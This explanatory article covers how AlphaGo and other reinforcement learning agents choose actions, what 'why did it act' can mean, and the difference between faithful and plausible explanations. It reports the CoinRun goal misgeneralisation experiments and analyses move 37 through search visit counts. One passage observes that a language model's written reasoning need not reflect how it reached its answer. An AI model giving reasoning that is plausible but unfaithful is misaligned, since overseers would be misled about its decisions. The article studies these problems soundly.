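# Can explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents reveal why they acted, and what did AlphaGo teach about Go?

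## How AlphaGo and other reinforcement learning agents choose actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play board and video games, steer robots and, more recently, write solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which the London company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

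A reinforcement learning agent outputs an action but no explanation for it. Training favours moves that win, and a program can win without any account of why its moves are good. People who want to know why it acted have to infer the reason from its behaviour, the calculations it stored along the way, or the inner workings of its neural networks. How much they can learn depends on how the agent chooses an action in a given situation.

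### States, actions and rewards

Zemmari's *Basic Concepts in RL* introduces reinforcement learning with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. For example, on a three-by-three grid, the robot might start in the bottom left corner, with the goal in the top right corner and an obstacle in the middle square.

*Part 1*, OpenAI's tutorial on the key concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the situation. Here the robot's square is enough to describe it. The actions are the moves up, down, left and right. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a number, say −1 for every move and a further 10 for reaching the goal. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Going round the obstacle on either side takes four moves and has a return of 6. If the robot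 steps back once and corrects itself, it takes six moves and the return is 4.

Many systems also discount future rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. According to Stanford's *RL Basics*, rewards about a hundred steps away still matter with a factor of 0.99, while the effective horizon is about ten steps with a factor of 0.9. AlphaGo does not discount rewards because only the final result counts in Go.

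The policy is the function that gives each available action a probability in a given state. In the starting corner, it might give "up" and "right" one half each. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and the value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. If the robot goes straight to the goal half the time and makes the six-move detour the other half, the starting square has a value of 5. The same square would have a lower value under a worse policy, so a value always depends on the policy the agent follows. In practice, the true value is unknown and the agent works with an estimate.

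The robot learns by trying routes and shifting its policy towards actions that preceded high returns. A table with one row for each of the eight free squares could hold everything it needs to learn. Go has far too many positions for such a table. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess.

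Deep reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Introduction* defines as reinforcement learning combined with deep learning, replaces the table with a deep neural network, a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Unlike a table, the network can then handle positions that never came up in training. But most of the difficulty in explaining these agents starts with the fact that a person can't read any meaning from a single weight, whereas anyone can look up a square in the robot's table and see what the robot has learned about it.

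### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with two separate empty points inside it, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would repeat the previous position. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules used in AlphaGo's matches, each side counts its stones and the empty points they surround, and the larger total wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation, called komi, which was 7.5 points in those matches. When the players are unequal, the weaker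 one can take handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start. Play usually begins in the corners, where territory is easiest to enclose, and over the centuries players have settled on many standard corner sequences, called joseki, that they consider fair to both sides.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

A computer could in principle solve Go by following every line of play to its end. AlphaGo makes the search manageable by using a policy to narrow it to a few promising moves in each position and a value estimate that lets it stop well before the end of the game. DeepMind trained neural networks for both.

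The team first trained the policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS internet server by high-ranked players (6 to 9 dan). Training adjusted the network to make the human's move in each position more probable. The input was the board and information calculated from it, such as the number of liberties of each group. On positions held back from training, the best version of the network picked the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the previous best result from other research teams.

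Imitating people is a different aim from winning, so the team made a copy of the imitation network and trained it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made all the moves the network had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Even blunders became more probable when the network won, so the method relied on a large number of games, about 1.28 million in a single day, to separate good moves from bad. The training signal did not indicate which move had decided a game or why. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

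The team trained the value network last. It takes a position and returns one number, a prediction of who will win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the games used for training and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a separate game, and the errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The network estimates the result if the self-play policy were to finish the game for both sides. This is a good guide to the position, but it isn't the result under perfect play.

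### How the search picks a move

During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations to build a tree of possible continuations from the current position.

Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree one move at a time. At each step, the program favours moves that led to good results in earlier simulations, but it also adds a bonus for moves that few simulations have tried and that have a high prior, which is the probability the policy network gives a move before any search. The bonus shrinks as more simulations try the move, so the program examines a move with a high prior early but stops favouring it if its results are poor.

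When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position using the value network's prediction and a rollout, in which a much smaller and faster policy plays the game to the end for both sides. This small policy picks the human expert's move only 24.2% of the time, but takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. The program averages the two evaluations with equal weight and uses the result to update every move on the path back to the start. Once a position at the edge has had enough visits, it joins the tree with its own priors. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most often rather than the one with the highest average, because a few lucky simulations can inflate an average.

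This version of AlphaGo took its priors from a policy network trained on human games, so a prior is close to an estimate of how likely a strong human player would be to choose the move. The team had a stronger policy network from self-play, but the search worked better with the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

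The search contributed a great deal of the strength. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games, the policy network alone rated 1,517. With search it reached 2,177 when only the value network evaluated positions, 2,416 when only rollouts did, and 2,890 with both. A version spread over many machines rated 3,140, and in October 2015 this version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games. (Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits.)

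The program that played Lee Sedol in Seoul five months later was a later version. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* calls it AlphaGo Lee and lists the differences: larger networks, longer training, and a value network trained on fast games played by the full program, including its search. It won 4–1, losing the fourth game. In the second game it played move 37, which few professionals would have considered.

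### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and trained without human games. It uses one network, instead of two, to output both the move probabilities and the value. Its input is the stones on the board and the recent history of the game, without the prepared features. It also drops rollouts, so the network alone evaluates positions at the edge of the search tree.

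The larger change is that AlphaGo Zero used search as part of its training. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, and the visit counts usually pointed to a better move than the network's own first choice. Training then moved the network's move probabilities towards those visit counts, and its prediction of the winner towards the actual result. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave it better moves to imitate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

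| Program | How it learned | Elo rating | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games, then self-play | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games, then self-play | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Zero's method, but starting from human games | 4,858 | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | self-play only | 5,185 | none |
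| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | self-play only | 3,055 | none |

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to not being limited by human knowledge. The ratings support this only in part. AlphaGo Master, which added human data to the same learning algorithm and network design, was rated 327 points below Zero but more than 1,100 above AlphaGo Lee. In the team's own comparison, changes to the network design added about 1,200 points. Human games may therefore have held the program back somewhat, but most of the progress since the Lee Sedol match seems to have come from better engineering.

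There is better evidence that Zero learned to play differently from people. The team trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them more accurately than Zero's network did, yet Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues also found that Zero discovered several human joseki by itself and later preferred variations that no one had known. Zero mastered ladders, the long capturing chases that beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

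DeepMind did not release any of these programs. Go players came to use two open-source ones that follow the published method. Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in 2017, is a reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained on their own computers. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, also learns by self-play but needs far less computation. It predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. Both programs show the user candidate moves, win rates and expected continuations.

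### With search, without search, and with written reasoning

AlphaGo Zero can play without search. Its network processes the position once, and the program plays the move with the highest probability. Many agents for video games and robots always choose actions this way. They have no separate step for considering alternatives, so they leave no record of any. Even without search, the network's rating of 3,055 is close to that of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. Either much of Go can be compressed into immediate judgement, or the network looks ahead to some extent within its own layers, but the rating alone is not enough to tell which.

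An agent with an explicit search, such as the full AlphaGo or KataGo, records a prior, a visit count and an average result for every move it examines. It then uses a fixed rule, written by its programmers, to choose a move from those numbers.

The terms "state", "action" and "reward" also apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning, though less obviously. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and an action is the next fragment of text or, in models that operate software, a command. The reward might depend on whether a final answer is correct or code passes its tests. Many such models write pages of reasoning before they answer or act, and since that text becomes part of the state, it can influence what follows. Although this reasoning looks much more like an explanation than AlphaGo's visit counts do, no fixed rule connects it to the action, and a reward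 for correct answers does not by itself require the reasoning to describe accurately how the model reached them.

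## What it means to ask why a trajectory was chosen

In a simple example, an agent steps left or right along a corridor of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. In training it starts on any square from 1 to 6, and a coin always lies on square 7, next to the end wall. Each step has a reward of −1, the coin adds 10, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the coin. By the end of training it steps right on every square. From square 4 it reaches the coin in three steps, with a return of 7.

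Someone who asks why the agent stepped right on square 4 could have at least five different questions in mind.

### Five answers to "why did it do that?"

| Kind of answer | Example | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Stepping right was the quickest way to the coin. | The layout and the rewards |
| History | In training, steps to the right came before rewards, so training made them more probable. | The training record |
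| Cause | The coin was on the right. If it had been on the left, the agent would have stepped left. | The agent's behaviour when someone moves the coin |
| Mechanism | Part of the network detected the coin and raised the probability of "right". | The network's weights and activity |
| Plan | The network represented the walk to square 7, and this led to the first step. | The network's activity, and what the agent does when someone alters it |

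The justification and the history are true however the agent works inside, but the other three answers may be false. Training could have produced an agent that looks for the coin and steps towards it, or one that steps right whatever it sees. The two behave identically as long as the coin stays on square 7. If training produced the second, the coin made no difference to the agent's choice, its network need not detect coins, and it may have no plan.

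Miller's (2017) review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes justification from explanation in the strict sense. A justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how the agent reached it. The two are easy to confuse when the agent is capable, because a knowledgeable observer can find reasons for almost any good move.

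The history explains the agent's habits better than it explains this step. Miller reports a similar distinction in how people explain each other's actions. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, they may cite a person's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires the person acted on, or what lies behind those reasons, such as culture or personality. "Her parents taught her to be polite" helps explain why a woman gave up her seat on a bus, but it leaves open whether she noticed that the man beside her was ill.

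Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who divides "why?" into "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round, but their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because their designers had a use for round ones. Both questions apply to a trained agent. Like the purpose of a ball bearing, "to get the coin" is certainly what the developers wanted, but it may not be what the agent was aiming at.

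Knowing what caused an action is also different from knowing the mechanism that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats accounts based on mechanisms and accounts based on interventions as different approaches. Most people know that a switch turns on the light without knowing how the wiring runs. With a neural network, by contrast, a researcher can often print out every multiplication that led to the step and still not know whether the coin mattered.

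### Contrastive questions

One of Miller's main findings is that people who ask "why?" want to know why one thing happened rather than something else they expected. They rarely want every cause. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed. It doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been an equally good reason to do that.

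On square 4 the only foil is a step to the left. In Go, the question "why did AlphaGo play there?" has too many foils for one answer to cover. A professional who expected the usual joseki move needs a different answer from one who expected a capture on the other side of the board.

A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes this condition from Lipton and illustrates it with a bird. If someone asks why the bird isn't a magpie, mentioning its beak and feathers doesn't help, because magpies have those too. A useful answer would mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Such an answer is also easier to give than a complete one. Miller notes that six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled an animal a beetle instead of a spider, even though flies and bees also have six legs.

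A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of explaining why a man who lives near a waste incinerator has lung problems. Someone who knows where he lives needs to hear what the incinerator's particles do to the lungs, but the man's address is enough for someone who already knows about the particles.

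Miller warns against confusing the foil with a counterfactual. The foil is a different outcome, such as a step to the left. He uses "counterfactual" to mean a situation in which the supposed cause is absent, such as a corridor with the coin somewhere else. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that researchers often treat the two as the same, and that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes. It is clearer in Go, where we can ask why the agent played one move rather than another in a given position, or how the position would have to differ for it to play the other move.

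Not everyone agrees that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity, in which case the answer has to follow an unbroken chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a broader doubt from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who suspects that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts well. Either way, a question with a stated foil is easier to test, but it can contain a hidden assumption. For example, asking why the agent took this route rather than that one assumes that the agent compared routes.

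### Causes as differences under intervention

A falling barometer often comes before a storm because low air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain theories, including James Woodward's, that treat a cause as something one could change in order to change its effect. On these theories, the barometer's fall doesn't cause the storm, because turning the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather.

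The change has to be "surgical", meaning it can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match will still find that low readings go with storms. Similarly, patients who take a useless drug may recover because of the placebo effect, so their recovery doesn't show that the drug works.

In the corridor, the coin, the end wall and the right-hand direction always go together during training, so watching the agent cannot show which of them it follows. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) presents a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(right | coin on the left) is the probability of a step to the right among the recorded cases where the coin was on the left, and the training record contains no such cases. P(right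 | do(coin on the left)) is the probability of that step after someone has put the coin there. This second probability is 1 for an agent that always steps right and 0 for one that steps towards the coin.

With the agent on square 4 and the coin on square 2, the coin-seeking agent turns left and gets a return of 8. The other agent walks to the end wall and never gets the coin. Moving the coin from square 7 to square 6 would not have distinguished the two agents, because both would still have stepped right. An intervention can therefore separate competing explanations only if they predict different behavior.

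The scene doesn't always explain why an agent stepped right rather than left. The coin's position explains the choice if the agent was seeking the coin. But if the agent always steps right, nothing in the scene made the difference, so any answer has to come from its training or its mechanism.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

"It went right to get the coin" sounds equally convincing whichever agent is in the corridor. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. They wrote about language systems, but the distinction applies directly to agents. The coin explanation is faithful for the agent that looks for the coin, but for the other agent it is a rationalisation, meaning a plausible reason that played no part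 in producing the step.

An explanation can be a sound argument for the right answer and still be unfaithful, because it may have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes this point from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince people of the model's output, whether or not that output was correct.

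Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. They also reject usefulness as a test, using an imagined system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

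An unfaithful explanation can have serious consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an unfaithful explanation may be worst here when it is plausible, because the judge would have less reason to rely on an obviously poor one.

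They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process and so must differ from it somewhere. They propose degrees of faithfulness, which might vary between tasks or kinds of input. This is reasonable for a network with millions of weights, but the coin explanation isn't even slightly faithful for an agent that ignores coins. It predicts every step in training, even though the coin has no effect on those steps.

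### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can use these distinctions to argue that post-hoc explanations of trajectories claim more than they can establish:

1. To choose a trajectory, an agent must represent it.
2. An agent that acts at once picks single actions and may represent no trajectory.
3. Different internal causes can produce the same recorded behaviour.
4. Many post-hoc methods see only behaviour.

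It follows that such methods cannot establish why an agent chose a trajectory, and that sometimes the agent did not choose one. The first conclusion depends on premises 3 and 4, and the second on premises 1 and 2, so either can be true even if the other is false.

Whether choosing a trajectory requires representing it depends partly on what "choose" means. The robot in the three-by-three grid has only a table of preferred moves, which contains no routes, yet it will take a shortest route to the goal from any square. One could say that it chose the route one step at a time, which would make premise 1 false, or that it chose the steps and the route was the result. The second description fits the contrastive question better, because anyone who asks "why this route rather than that one?" assumes that something compared the two.

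There are also cases in between. An agent might represent its destination but not the route. A value estimate, such as the 7 for square 4, reflects the future coin and the three steps, but it doesn't record which squares the agent will cross.

An agent can behave as though it has planned a route when it hasn't. Miller describes the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people pursuing a goal will try other means when the first one fails. If a wall stood between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo would climb it or knock it down, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet would stop. Such persistence is good evidence of a goal but weaker evidence of a planned route, since the grid robot will still reach its goal using only the table if it is pushed onto a different square.

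Premise 2 applies to agents that play without search, such as AlphaGo Zero's network on its own, and not to the full AlphaGo, which searches before each move. Even for agents without search, the premise is only that they *may* represent no trajectory. Researchers have found networks that do hold plans, so finding out whether a particular network does requires experiments on that network.

Premise 3 has a weaker and a stronger form. The two corridor agents agree in every recorded situation but differ in others, which is enough to support the weaker form. To support the stronger form, we can compare the grid robot's table with a program that recalculates a shortest route at every step, using the same tie-breaking rule. They choose the same action from every square, so no record of their actions could tell them apart, even though only the program has a plan.

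Many tests of explanations nevertheless assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption. They state it to bring it into the open, and leave whether it is valid for later work. Researchers rely on it when they fit a simple model to a complicated one and judge the simple model by how often the two agree. The table and the route-finding program would score perfectly on this measure, even though they work differently.

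Many explanation methods, though not all, use only an agent's behaviour. Lee's thesis describes several systems that generate sentences about an agent's actions from templates or from features of its state. Lee writes that these systems may increase users' trust but provide no evidence that the sentences reflect how the agent decides. Other methods use the network itself. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, although tests have found cases where they mislead. For one target of explanation, the outcome that an agent intended, there is also a formal proof of impossibility.

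#### Can experiments answer the sceptic?

Researchers can run new trials as well as study the existing record. If they move the coin, one well-chosen trial separates the two corridor agents. The argument therefore fails wherever the competing explanations predict different behaviour. But each trial rules out only the explanations it was designed to test. For example, an agent that heads for the end wall would also have ignored the coin on square 2.

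Lee found a further difficulty with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player has to avoid enemies. Lee and several colleagues built a version whose state they could alter, for example to test what an agent would have done without a certain enemy. The trained agents performed far worse in the altered states, including valid states that ordinary play could never reach. Lee attributes this to poor generalisation. An agent's move in an altered state may therefore reflect only its failure to generalise to that state, and reveal little about why it made the original move.

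When two agents behave alike in every situation, researchers have to look inside. They could open the table and the route-finding program and see which one contained a route. Neural networks have no such labelled parts, and a pattern that looks like a route might not affect the action. Jacovi and Goldberg make a related point about models whose designers call them "inherently interpretable". Researchers once treated attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more than others, as a ready-made explanation of the model's output, until several studies cast doubt on this. Researchers need to test a supposed plan the same way as the coin, by changing it and seeing whether the action changes.

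Dennett's work suggests a different reply, that a useful explanation may not need a plan. Miller lists Dennett's three stances, which are ways to predict what a system will do. People taking the physical stance predict from the system's physics, and those taking the design stance predict from what its makers built it to do. Those taking the intentional stance treat the system as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what is sensible given them. People readily take the intentional stance. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Someone sharing a road with a self-driving car may need no more explanation than "it wants to turn left".

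This reply succeeds to the extent that the description predicts what the agent will do, so the description still has to name the right goal. The intentional descriptions "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" both fit every step in training, but one of them fails when the coin is moved.

### The CoinRun experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like the corridor one in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent was a neural network that received the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different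 levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

The team then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

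An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one, so the team worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, the agent missed the coin less often than this baseline. The coin may therefore have had some small effect on the agent's behavior. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

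The agent's mistaken goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To test which fitted better, the team then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right, which fits the goal of moving right better.

The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal. Its network outputs a policy and, separately, a value estimate that training uses to improve the policy. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. Anyone who explained the agent's movements from these estimates would have said it was heading for the wall. That explanation would have been unfaithful to what the agent did, even though it was based on the agent's own network.

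Two more games produced the same kind of mismatch. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The answer to the contrastive question "why the gem rather than the line?" is clearly that colour counted for more than shape. In the other game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When they were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

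To decide when it makes sense to speak of a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues used a calculation that resembles a measurable version of the intentional stance. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

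p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability assigned to each reward or rule in advance. If the first total is larger, pursuit of a goal explains the trajectory better. The team tested this on trajectories they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. When a trajectory led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the calculated probability of an agent was 0.9999. When it wandered at random until it met a memorised path, the probability was 0.07. The team concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. It also uses only behaviour, so even a very high probability is not evidence of a plan inside the network.

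CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent whenever it reached the coin, but the training levels gave it no reason to prefer "go to the coin" to "go right". Langosco and colleagues think that when two goals fit the training equally well, an agent tends to learn the easier one. An agent's reward history is therefore poor evidence of its goal.

Later work confirmed the effect and clarified when it occurs. Rohin Shah and colleagues reproduced it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that an agent learned to go to the coin wherever it was if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) shows how a success rate can hide the problem. A standard agent trained with coins at the end got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to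 avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Similarly, in the corridor, an agent that can only step right will find the coin half the time if the coin and the agent start on random squares. The paper's method, ACE, let an agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information. In at least one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

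## Move 37 and what AlphaGo's search record explains

Unlike the CoinRun agents, AlphaGo left a search record for every move it chose. The best known is move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, played on 10 March 2016.

### The move and the reaction

AlphaGo played Black. Lee held the lower right corner and had just placed a stone about halfway up the right side, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit, a move on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone and nearer the centre. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and builds strength in the centre, but it lets the opponent take the territory underneath. Players often accept that trade against a stone on the third line, but it looks bad against one on the fourth, where the territory is a row deeper.

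The move looked like a mistake to the announcers and to many of the players in the room, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). The blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also describes it as looking at first like a beginner's move that let White secure the whole right side. Well over half the points on the board lie within three lines of the edge. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, called the move creative and unique. Lee left his chair with his clock running and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. He didn't take the territory on the right because he felt he had to defend the area above it.

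Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind, according to Google DeepMind's page about the program. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised the program's makers too.

Lee resigned after 211 moves, but it isn't clear how much move 37 had to do with it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, but Lee said he never felt he was leading. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. The evidence that the move was good is better. In AI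 Sensei's KataGo analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

### The estimate of 1 in 10,000

Accounts of move 37 usually add that there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. The figure comes from DeepMind, in a first-person post that Google published at the end of the match. The post gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. It attributes the number to "our data" and doesn't explain the calculation.

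The most likely source is the prior from the policy network that DeepMind trained on human games. One player in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the chance of move 78 at less than 1 in 10,000, and guesses that this number came from the policy network.

On that reading, some retellings change what the figure means. IT Brew, for example, writes that AlphaGo determined that only 1 in 10,000 human players would have made the move. DeepMind didn't survey any players. The figure came from a network that had learned from games on an internet server, and its estimate for this one position may have been far off for a professional of Lee's strength. Researchers could check such small probabilities across many positions by counting how often people play moves that the network rates at about 0.0001, but the post reports no such check.

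The estimate explains why the audience was surprised better than it explains why AlphaGo played the move. A low prior counts against a move in AlphaGo's search, so something else in the search must have outweighed the low prior.

### How the search can choose an improbable move

At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, and P is the move's prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that tried the move. The constant c, which the developers set, controls how much weight the search gives to moves it has hardly tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

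An invented position with only two moves worth considering shows how the rule works. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and c is 1. Move A, the obvious one, has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0, an even chance of winning. Move B has a prior of 0.0001. Its value starts at 0 because the search has no results for it yet, but every simulation of it returns 0.12, a 56% chance of winning.

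At first every simulation goes to A. As A's visits add up, its bonus shrinks, while B's bonus slowly grows with the square root of N. The bonuses are equal when 0.5 / (1 + N) = 0.0001, which happens after about 5,000 simulations. The next simulation goes to B, which turns out to be better, and all later simulations go there too. B needs about another 5,000 to match A's visits.

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Move played if the search stops |
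|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0158 | 0.0032 | A |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | A |
| 5,001 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0071 | 0.1235 | A |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.0089 | 0.1200 | A |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.0100 | 0.1200 | B |

Given the same board and networks, the program plays A with a search budget of 8,000 simulations and B with a budget of 12,000. If a cause is something one could change to change the outcome, the search budget is one cause of the move, although no Go player would think to mention it when explaining a move.

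In the example, the program plays A after 8,000 simulations, although its search record gives B a higher average value (0.12, against 0 for A). It plays A only because the search found B too late for B to collect enough visits. Someone who saw only the move might sensibly, but wrongly, conclude that the program rated A more highly. After 4,000 simulations, the record would contain nothing about B except its prior and a starting value that nobody had calculated.

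That starting value can matter a lot. If A were worth 0.1 instead of 0, B would still be the better move, but the search would first try it only after about a million simulations, when B's bonus alone was large enough to make up the difference. The prior matters too. If B's prior in the original example had been 0.001, the search would have tried B after about 500 simulations and preferred it after about 1,000.

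In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey considers whether AlphaGo, as trained by the time of the match, was bound to play the move. Bailey reasons that the move's action value, the Q in the formula, must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. The example suggests that this claim is too strong, because a small advantage over the alternatives is enough if the search runs for long enough. Bailey also points out that the search involves chance, since the rollouts pick moves at random according to the fast policy's probabilities. When two moves have similar visit counts, a second search of the same position might choose the other one. Google's post gives no visit counts or values for move 37, so we can't tell from the published figure how close AlphaGo came to playing a different move.

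### Questions that the record answers

A search record has an advantage over most explanations of neural networks because it contains the numbers that produced the move. AlphaGo's programmers wrote the rule that it plays the move with the most visits, so nobody has to infer it. The statement "it played B because B had 5,001 visits and A had 5,000" therefore accurately describes the last stage of the decision.

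The record also contains the principal variation, the continuation that the search currently rates best for both sides. This can explain why the program chose one move over another if the difference between them shows up on the board within a few turns. If a player wonders why the program didn't capture three stones, a continuation in which Black captures them and then loses a whole group answers the question, and the player can check it without trusting the program.

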